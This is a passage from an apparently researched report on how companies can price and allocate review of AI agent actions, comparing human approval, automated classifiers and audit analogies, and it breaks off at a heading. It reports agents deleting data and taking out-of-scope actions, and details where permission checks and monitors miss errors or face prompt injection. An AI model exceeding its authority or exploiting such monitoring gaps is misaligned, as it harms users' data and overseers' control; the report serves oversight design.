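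0.9998 × $50 + 0.0002 × $2,000,000 ≈ $450.

The rare exposure accounts for almost 90% of this mean but happens only about once in five years. A given year has an 82% chance of having none, so the company's records for that year would probably show an average harm of $50. If one occurred, the year's average would be $2,050. By the rule of three, after 1,000 errors without an exposure, the company could conclude only that fewer than about three errors in 1,000 cause one. The true mean could therefore be as high as about $6,000.

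Suppose review catches half of the errors and costs $1.50 per action, including false alarms. Whether to review an action then depends on which figure the company uses for H.

| Figure used for H | H | Value of reviewing one action |
|---|---|---|
| Average in a year without an exposure | $50 | $0.25 |
| True mean | $450 | $2.25 |
| 99.9th percentile | $50 | $0.25 |
| 99.99th percentile | $2 million | $10,000 |

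Review is justified under the true mean, but not under the mean in the year's records. A high percentile is a poor guide because it either leaves out the exposure or counts every error as an exposure. It works better when losses rise gradually, as when deciding how much cash to keep in reserve.

Even the true mean is misleading if the company applies it to every action. Suppose only the 2,000 actions a year that touch the customer database can cause an exposure. Errors in those actions cost about $20,050 on average, and all other errors cost $50 each. Reviewing all 100,000 actions would cost $150,000 and prevent $225,000 of harm, but reviewing only the 2,000 would cost $3,000 and still prevent about $200,000.

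Losses usually come in many sizes. In a Pareto distribution, a common model of heavy tails, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and a lower α makes huge losses more likely. With α at 1.2, the mean is six times the smallest loss, and the most harmful 1% of errors cause 46% of the total harm. With α at 1.1, the mean is eleven times the smallest loss. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so the average of the company's recorded losses never settles, however long it keeps records.

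One $2 million loss also counts the same in the mean as 40,000 losses of $50. A firm with $1 million in reserve could pay for the small losses over 40 years but could not survive the large one. Knight Capital's loss nearly exhausted its capital, and another company later acquired it. For losses on that scale, a fixed ceiling makes more sense. The firm decides the most it can afford to lose and requires approval for any agent action that risks more, however unlikely the loss.

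A ceiling on losses avoids the need to estimate a tiny probability, but someone still has to recognise which actions could exceed it, and that can be hard. The PocketOS agent's deletion, for example, looked like a repair in a test environment. Permissions and spending limits can enforce a ceiling without relying on anyone's judgement at the time. The mean loss, estimated separately for each kind of action, is then a reasonable guide to the smaller losses that remain.

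### Putting a price on the loss

A company has to express H in money to compare it with a reviewer's wages. One measure is replacement cost, the cost of rebuilding whatever the agent destroyed. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Swedish production company that lost the finished episodes of a reality show. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster denied that an agent had acted independently and said that the main problem was a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so the replacement cost is the cost of editing it again.

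That figure leaves out the cost of delay. The broadcaster had to postpone the November premiere to the following year. Replacement cost also can't measure the harm when nobody can rebuild what was lost. Grigorev had a plan for reconstructing his current course, but without Amazon's snapshot, the students' work from older courses would have been permanently lost.

Liability is what the company would have to pay others under the law or a contract. It includes third-party losses only if those people can claim and actually do. In the catalogue example, ten days of late deliveries cost 500 customers $30 each. Hardly anyone would sue over $30, so the company might owe almost nothing for $15,000 of harm. Contracts can also limit what a supplier has to pay. Replit's chief executive offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025), but a refund depends on the price of the software, not the value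 of the data.

An insurance premium can serve as an outside estimate of expected loss. If an insurer charges $4,000 a year to cover a possible $2 million loss, it presumably expects to pay out less than $4,000 a year on average, which implies a yearly chance of loss below one in 500. But the policy may exclude some agent errors, carry a deductible and cap the payout. The insurer also has only a few years of data on agent errors, so its estimate of a rare disaster may be little better than the company's own. And it may be impossible to put a fair dollar value on some losses, such as the exposure of a medical record.

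Insurance moves a loss to someone else without making it smaller. Suppose a policy pays $1.9 million of the $2 million database exposure. The company's average loss per error falls from $450 to $70. Reviewing an action then saves the company only 35 cents, less than the $1.50 the review costs, so it would stop reviewing. The exposures would continue at the same rate, and the customers whose records leaked would be no better off.

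## How many errors human and automated reviewers catch

The deletion and email examples assumed a reviewer who catches half of all wrong actions. That rate seems too high for people who approve an agent's commands one at a time. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, people caught about one dangerous command in seven, while an automated check caught nearly nine in ten. Catch rates for both are very different in other tests, largely because the errors and the information given to reviewers differed.

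### People and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

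People also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's prompts, most of which are probably harmless. Testers late in a session therefore refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than typical users refuse commands of any kind. This comparison is rough because the two groups are different people, and Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands.

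Review can be worthwhile even when the catch rate is low. Review of the database deletion broke even at a catch rate of 3.2%, so even a tired reviewer who caught 5% of errors would be worth five minutes of wages. Review of the customer email would need a catch rate of about 81% to break even, far above anything the testers achieved.

Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. For 5% of users the rule covered every command, and for another 43% it covered programs that can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Manual approval may therefore stop even fewer errors in practice than it did in the study, because users can't catch errors in actions they are never asked to approve.

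The same users are much less likely to approve when Claude Code shows them a plan, and they reject 39% of the time. Some may reject a safe plan because they thought of a better design, so this isn't a catch rate. But it suggests that people will object when they get one decision about the whole task instead of dozens about its parts.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto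 mode.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions, auto mode would have had more serious harm per session overall.

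The experiment also has limits. Testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer might read a command more carefully if it would delete their own database. But the testers knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it benefits if customers let agents run for longer. The programmer Willison (2026) agreed that the automated check is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

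Even so, having something at stake would have to make people six and a half times as likely to catch a dangerous command for them to match the classifier. The more serious doubt is whether the classifier would do as well on errors that are harder to recognise.

### Why people miss errors

Approval fatigue sets in partly because almost every prompt is harmless. People learn that approving is nearly always right, so they quickly approve a dangerous command that looks like the previous fifty. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company that loosens its checks because users always approve could therefore be mistaking fatigue or pressure for trust.

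People catch more when errors are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. The session was also short, with less than two and a half minutes spent on decisions, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Any of these differences could help explain why the catch rate was over four times that of Anthropic's testers.

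In another version of Yan's experiment, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to a person for review, including all seven that went too far. People still approved those seven 46% of the time. Reviewers can therefore approve actions that go too far even when they see only the ones a model has flagged as suspicious.

The catch rate also varied greatly by action. Among people who had to approve each action by hand, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The study counts both approvals as misses because the task included neither action, though many people may have been happy with the phone call and approved it deliberately.

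Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its users become complacent. They name four conditions for effective oversight: users need to know what the agent can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before the damage spreads. An approval prompt gives users a chance to step in, but without the other three conditions, they call such oversight nominal.

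Passi and Singh's example from a biology lab shows how easily a person can approve bad work. Researchers asked an agent to compare the walking speeds of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged the speeds of all the flies, but it used the speed of only one. That fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range, and someone who checked only the result would have passed it. The lab found the error by reconstructing what the agent had done, which can be slow. In another case Passi and Singh cite, five agents exchanged 7,230 words of messages to answer one geography question.

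Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". As a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. A programmer who has stopped writing database commands may eventually be unable to tell a dangerous one from a safe one.

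Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives its user a result to evaluate, while an agent asks its user to authorise one step in a longer plan, which takes far more attention to follow. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. This is plausible, but much of their evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from older kinds of automation, users' own reports and tasks such as essay writing. There is much more direct evidence for the decline within a single session, which Anthropic measured.

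Their remedies include giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks, and having them record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. Like Reid and colleagues, they recommend planting known errors, which also makes errors less rare for the reviewer. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff rather than improve oversight.

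### What the prompt shows

A careful reviewer will still miss an error that the approval prompt doesn't reveal. Of the 290 reports of file damage and leaks in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave too little information, usually because it showed the command instead of what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt may show a routine-looking command to run a setup script, but not what is in the script.

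In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much extra information helps. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the individual invoices, which nobody could discover from the request alone.

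They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests stopped | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
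| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Organising those facts may have helped further, but with 20 people per prompt, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People took about twice as long with the better prompts as with the short description, and they refused more safe requests. The extra time and refusals are worth accepting when an agent wants to delete a database, but not when it makes routine edits. Since half the requests were unsafe, the volunteers were probably more suspicious than they would be at work.

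More information can also increase people's confidence without improving their accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, people supervised the agent through its usual display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

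The second study tried three ways to summarise the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so some of this gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. But the flowchart may also have contributed, because it draws attention to the agent's process, and people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable.

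The third study compared the usual display with a new one that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. When people spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48, which could easily be chance. When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. This higher confidence could do harm if confident reviewers are less likely to ask a colleague for a second look.

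### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment office provides a rare comparison of automated decisions with decisions that a person had also handled. Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer program looked for people who had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. It decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The state later rechecked 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the program had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. (An often-quoted error rate of 93%, which the Associated Press (2017) reported that January, came from an earlier stage, when the state had rechecked 22,427 cases.)

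The figures don't establish that investigators caught about half of the errors. The state did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the referred cases may have been stronger from the start. The recheck also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out any false accusations that investigators dropped. And in most reversed cases, people had not intended to commit fraud but had still received benefits they should not have.

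The errors that remained after an investigator was involved are more informative. In May 2017, after rechecking 14,454 of these cases, the agency published its reasons for reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding depended on spreading a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned all their wages in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been working while claiming. All other reasons together led to reversals in only about 13% of the cases.

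An investigator who accepted the averaged wages would repeat the program's mistake, however carefully they read the file. Doubling the number of investigators would not have removed this error. The agency needed weekly wage records or a rule against averaging, and the US Department of Labor eventually imposed such a rule.

### How an automated check decides

Anthropic explains that Claude Code's classifier examines an action in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The action runs if the first stage allows it; otherwise, the second stage looks at the same information, reasons at greater length and makes the final decision.

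The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might contain prompt injections. In the company's tests, including this material made the classifier less accurate. But without it, if the agent proposes to cancel job 123, the classifier may be unable to determine whose job that is.

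Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases where an agent had tried to do something dangerous without authority. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. With the second stage added, the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked fell to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions missed rose to 17%.

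Suppose 100 of every 10,000 actions are wrong. The second stage then prevents about 800 false alarms but misses about ten more errors. It is worth using unless a missed error costs more than about 77 times as much as a false alarm. In the earlier examples, a wrong email cost eight times as much as a false alarm, and a wrong database deletion cost 400 times as much. A company could therefore reasonably use both stages for emails but only the stricter first stage for deletions.

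The 17% miss rate is uncertain because the sample has only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only dangerous actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

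When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user directly. A person takes over approvals only after repeated blocks, and if no user is present, the session ends. This hand-over helps when the agent is stuck or keeps trying something dangerous, but it can't catch an error that the classifier allows, because no person sees that action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

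Automated reviewers have also been tested against deliberate attacks. In tests on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic also reports that none of Trajectory Labs' 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the check works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models without any check. The effect of review is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automated review, so the review stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

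### Why another test found that 81% got through

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested Claude Code's automated check and got a far worse result. They wrote 128 routine software maintenance requests and deliberately left the limits vague. For example, a request might make clear that the user wants old files deleted, but not which ones. The check let through 81.0% of the agent's actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change.

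Unlike Anthropic's test, this one included actions that the classifier never examines. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which skip the classifier. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those that did not. The 70.3% is the fairer measure of the classifier, but the 81% is more relevant to someone doing this kind of work because it covers everything the whole system lets through.

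The software also differed, since Ji and colleagues published their test in April 2026 and Anthropic strengthened the check before its August post. But the largest difference is probably in the errors. Anthropic's testers and classifier judged clearly dangerous commands, while in the stress test the same command could be right or wrong depending on a limit the user had not stated. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's earlier 17% to this difference in the work, and do not see the two results as contradictory.

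A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three agents' permission checks missed between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. They blocked authorised and out-of-scope actions at rates that were not clearly different (37% and 46% respectively for Claude Code), so their decisions gave almost no information about which actions were wrong.

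The reason was usually missing information. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but this restriction was not in the request. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, and had the checks judge the same actions again. Miss rates on the out-of-scope actions fell to 8% for Claude Code, between 20% and 26% for Codex, and 20% for Qwen Code. False alarm rates fell to 3% or less. When the agents redid the tasks from the beginning with these sentences included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

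With a stronger model as the checker, misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. They fell for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict at the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. These refusals also raised false alarms on one set of authorised actions from 23 to 134 out of 224.

| Test of Claude Code's check | Errors it had to catch | Share missed | False alarms |
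|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 prompts with clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, earlier test | 52 real actions beyond the user's authority | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier examined | Vague requests | 70% | 32% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Vague requests | 81% | Not comparable |
| Yang and colleagues, newer version | 24 actions under vague requests | 54% | 37% |
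| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | The same 24 actions | 8% | 2% |

The last two rows are based on few actions, and the check's results vary. When it was run three times on the 24 actions with the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16. The added sentences were always complete and correct because they came from the answer key. A real user might forget to mention a restriction or might not know about it.

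This check's catch rate varies with the kind of action, so a company shouldn't use 89% in all its calculations. That figure is reasonable for commands that look dangerous in almost any setting. For a clean-up job with vague limits, the company should assume a much lower rate or have the user state the limits first, which takes a few seconds.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

In Anthropic's August study, people and an automated classifier judged the same commands. The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught six of them. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

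People caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only six catches. The pattern still makes sense, since a command that a classifier misses probably won't look dangerous to a hurried person.

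For the database deletion, a check that catches 89% of errors would reduce the expected harm from $200 to about $22. A $6.49 human review would then have to catch about 30% of the remaining errors to be worth its cost. The testers' catch rate of 5.2% is far below that. A specialist who knows the database and takes five minutes might well reach 30%, so Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes makes sense only if the reviewer does more than glance at a prompt.

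Several AI reviewers can have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine leading models as judges on a labelling task. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6.

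Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites related work showing that how often every model fails at once limits the benefit of voting. Averaging the judges' scores can't remove an error they all make, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy. These judges labelled or compared text, not agent actions, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

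Reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes if they have different information. Yang and colleagues had ten combinations of models and settings judge job cancellations whose commands gave only the job's number. All were told the permitted scope, but they missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when they could not see the agent's earlier search results, which showed who owned each job, and 4% when they could. A second reviewer who looks up the job's owner would therefore catch many more out-of-scope cancellations than one who only rereads the command.

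## Dividing a limited amount of review time

A reviewer who looks up the owner of each job is more likely to catch a wrong cancellation but has time to check fewer cancellations. The rule for a single action ignores this tradeoff because it assumes that a company can buy as much review as it wants at a fixed price. But a company has a limited number of reviewers on a given day, and its agents may take thousands of actions. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene.

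The oversight budget is the total time reviewers have for a set of agent actions in a given period. Suppose a company has one reviewer, who can spend 480 minutes a day reading actions and catches half of the wrong ones. Its agents take 10,000 actions a day, of four kinds. Two of these are configuration changes, which alter the settings of live systems, and destructive operations, which delete or overwrite data.

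| Kind of action | Number a day | p | H | Minutes per review | Expected loss a day | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | 9,000 | 2% | $5 | 2 | $900 | $0.025 |
| Messages | 800 | 1% | $200 | 2 | $1,600 | $0.50 |
| Configuration changes | 180 | 2% | $1,000 | 2 | $3,600 | $5 |
| Destructive operations | 20 | 1% | $50,000 | 6 | $10,000 | $41.67 |

Without review, the company would lose an average of $16,100 a day. Reading every action once would take 20,080 minutes, a full day's work for 42 people, so the reviewer has to leave almost all of them unread.

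### Ranking by loss prevented per minute

Reviewing an action takes t minutes and prevents an expected loss of p × d × H. The company wants to review the set of actions with the largest total p × d × H whose total t is within B, the minutes available.

Suppose the reviewer reads a message and skips a configuration change. Moving those two minutes to the configuration change gives up $1 of prevented loss and gains $10. The same kind of swap improves any plan that includes an action worth less per minute than one it leaves out. The best plan is therefore to rank all the actions by

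p × d × H / t,

start at the top and stop when the time runs out. If false alarms are expensive, the company should first subtract their expected cost, (1 − p) × f × w, from p × d × H. A few minutes may go to waste at the end because the next review doesn't fit, but this hardly matters when reviews are short.

In the example, reviewing the destructive operations takes 120 minutes and reviewing the configuration changes takes the other 360. These reviews prevent $6,800 of the $16,100 expected loss, although they cover only 2% of the actions and no edits or messages.

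If the reviewer chose actions at random instead, 480 minutes would cover 2.4% of them and prevent about $190 of harm. Ranking by error probability alone would prevent even less, about $59. Edits and configuration changes tie for the highest error probability, at 2%, and there are 50 times as many edits, so the reviewer would spend nearly the whole day on edits. Ranking by harm alone happens to work best here, because harm varies ten-thousandfold between the four kinds of action and error probability only twofold.

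The estimates behind the ranking can be rough. Reviewing a configuration change prevents ten times as much loss per minute as reviewing a message, so the company could overestimate the harm from configuration changes fivefold and still review the right actions. If the catch rate were 20% for every action, the ranking would not change, but the loss prevented would fall to $2,720.

A more serious weakness is that the ranking treats the length of each review as fixed. If each six minutes spent on a destructive operation catches half of the remaining errors, much as in the earlier deletion example, the fourth six minutes still prevent $31.25 in losses. That is $5.21 a minute, slightly more than a first look at a configuration change prevents. The best plan would then be to spend the whole day on the 20 destructive operations, at 24 minutes each, which would prevent $9,375 in losses.

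If reviewers would never find the errors they missed at first, however long they read, the original plan is better. The company could test this by planting some errors and giving reviewers extra time to find them.

### What another hour is worth

Once the reviewer has read all the destructive operations and configuration changes, the most valuable actions left to review are messages, where each minute of review prevents 50 cents of loss. Another hour of review would therefore prevent $30 of loss, so the company should not hire a second reviewer at $60 an hour. It should not cut the first reviewer's hours either, since the last hour of the day goes to configuration changes and prevents $300 of loss.

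Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price, which can be very different from the average value per unit. A second reviewer would cost $480 a day and prevent only $240 of loss a day, but a manager might hire one after seeing that the current reviewer prevents an average of $850 of loss an hour.

The shadow price also helps when actions arrive one at a time and the agent can't wait for a ranking at the end of the day. The reviewer can read any action whose review is worth more than, say, $1 a minute and let the rest through. On a day with 40 destructive operations, the reviewer would not have time for all the configuration changes, so the cut-off would have to rise.

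Some reviews are compulsory, however little loss they prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example, from European data protection law, of decisions with legal effects on a person. If 100 of the 800 messages were decisions of this kind, reading them would take 200 minutes and prevent $100 of loss. That would leave no time to review 100 configuration changes, which would have prevented $1,000 of loss. Without more reviewer time, the company would therefore be $900 a day worse off. Adding 200 minutes would cost $200, so the company should now pay for more review, although it shouldn't have before.

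The same book applies a result by Gordon and Loeb from 2002 to the size of the whole budget. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a security breach, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The earlier formula for the length of a review, in which each minute removes a fraction κ of the remaining risk and costs θ, has the same ceiling. The best spending as a share of expected loss is

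log(u) / u, where u = κ × p × H / θ,

and this is never greater than 1/e. For the company in the example, the ceiling is about $5,900 a day, or 12 reviewers. It only rules out gross overspending, since one reviewer is enough.

### How Social Security chooses which awards to check

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has divided review time in this way for decades. State agencies decide who is disabled enough to receive benefits, and SSA must review at least half of their awards before paying them. The U.S. Code requires SSA, where feasible, to select the awards "most likely to be incorrect". A predictive model identifies those awards and draws a random sample from them, according to SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026).

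In the 2024 fiscal year, SSA reviewed 358,000 decisions at a cost of $74 million, or about $207 each including appeals. It sent 14,700 back to the states, which led to about 5,700 reversals. SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* estimates that 3,200 of those reversals will survive appeal and save $919 million over the recipients' lifetimes, or about $12 for every dollar spent. At that rate, about one review in 112 has a lasting effect, with an average saving of almost $290,000.

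SSA used to choose awards for review at random. In the 1988 fiscal year, it reviewed 58% of initial awards in one disability programme this way, for an estimated net saving of $55.3 million. *SSA Could Save Millions by Targeting Reviews of State Disability Decisions* (1990), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, estimated that SSA could have saved slightly more money at about half the cost by reviewing only 16.5% of awards, starting with the most error-prone kinds of case, such as back injuries and chronic lung disease. The table gives some of GAO's estimates, with the last column calculated from the others.

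| Share of awards reviewed, most error-prone first | Cost of review | Net savings | Benefits saved per extra dollar of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | $6.7 million | $58.1 million | $9.70 |
| 30.2% | $10.4 million | $77.9 million | $6.40 |
| 49.8% | $14.0 million | $85.6 million | $3.10 |
| 55.0% | $14.8 million | $86.6 million | $2.30 |

At a 55% review rate, the average dollar spent on review saved almost $7 in benefits. The last dollars spent saved only $2.30 each, still more than they cost. In 1990, Congress cut the required review rate from 65% to 50% and told the Social Security Administration to target its reviews.

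The 2024 savings also differed between programmes. Each dollar spent on review saved $14 in disability insurance, which covers people who have paid in through work, but only $3.30 in a separate benefit for people with very low incomes. Moving some reviewers to disability insurance might save more, but these figures are averages, and reviewing the next insurance award in the ranking could save much less than $14 per dollar. SSA has little freedom to test this because the law requires it to review half of the awards in each programme.

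Doctors were the scarcest reviewers, and in 1988 they could read only about a third of the files that SSA selected. SSA returned 2.2% of initial awards in this large review, compared with 3.1% in a smaller random sample where doctors read nearly every file. GAO's *SSA Quality Assurance Improvements Can Produce More Accurate Payments* (1994) estimates that having doctors read every file selected in 1992 would have cost $10 million more and saved another $84 million. Since the extra reading would have saved about eight times its cost, SSA should have paid for more of the doctors' time.

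SSA also tested whether to rank by probability alone or by probability multiplied by the money at stake, in a different kind of review that checks whether people already receiving benefits are still disabled. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2016) recommended considering expected savings for each person. By 2020, SSA had tried several such rankings and concluded that none saved enough to justify a change. Lifetime benefits probably vary much less between people than harm does between an edit and a deleted database, so SSA's result does not show that a company can ignore H.

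A larger gap in SSA's ranking is that it covers only decisions in the applicant's favour. GAO estimated that the states made about 42,000 wrong decisions in 1988, over 31,000 of them denials, which SSA rarely reviewed. Between 1980 and 1993, awards generally became more accurate and denials less so. State officials may have taken more care over the decisions that SSA checked, though other changes in the period may also explain the trend. SSA now reviews some denials too, but is not required to.

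A company that counts only its own losses would review the refunds its agent pays and ignore those the agent wrongly refuses.

### Flags that point to a suspected error

A ranking can direct a reviewer to a risky case, but the reviewer still has to find the error. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated the effect of an AI system that also points to the suspected mistake. SNAP is the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay for at least 5% of those benefits, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

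The simulation used federal records of errors that auditors had found to compare three ways of choosing what to check before payment. The first used a statistical model to rank households by risk, and reviewers then searched parts of each file, such as earned income. The second used AI to flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that did not match the payslip. The third combined the two by checking the flags first, starting with the riskiest households, and then searching the unflagged files.

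Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below that level, risk ranking 25, and AI flags 19. Where risk ranking and the combined method both succeeded, risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much.

However, the flags were simulated, and no AI system read a real file. The simulation flagged 80% of the recorded errors that a careful reader of the documents might notice, then added enough false flags to make one flag in five wrong. Checking a flag took five minutes and, if the error was real, had an 80% chance of correcting it. Searching one part of a file took ten minutes and had a 50% chance of correcting any error there.

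These assumptions account for much of the sevenfold difference. A minute spent on flags corrects 0.128 errors on average (0.8 × 0.8 / 5). A minute spent searching would correct 0.05 even if every part of a file that the reviewer opened contained an error, and most parts would not. The combined method still had an advantage when Chohlas-Wood varied the review times, the catch rates and the accuracy of the risk model.

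The number of jurisdictions that AI flags alone could bring below 6% was much less certain, ranging from 14 to 27 depending on which errors the AI could detect. For example, if an applicant never mentions a second job, nothing in the file will look inconsistent. In Massachusetts, the AI ran out of errors it could detect while the state was still above 6%, and reviewers had to search the unflagged files for the rest.

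A less ambitious check would be enough to change the company's hiring decision. The 2-cent automated check from the earlier email example would flag about 86 of the 800 daily messages, and 7.5% of those flagged would be wrong. Reading the flagged messages would prevent $3.74 of loss per minute of review, or $224 an hour. With the check, the company should pay for almost three more hours of review a day, whereas before it should not have paid for even one more.

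### Tired reviewers

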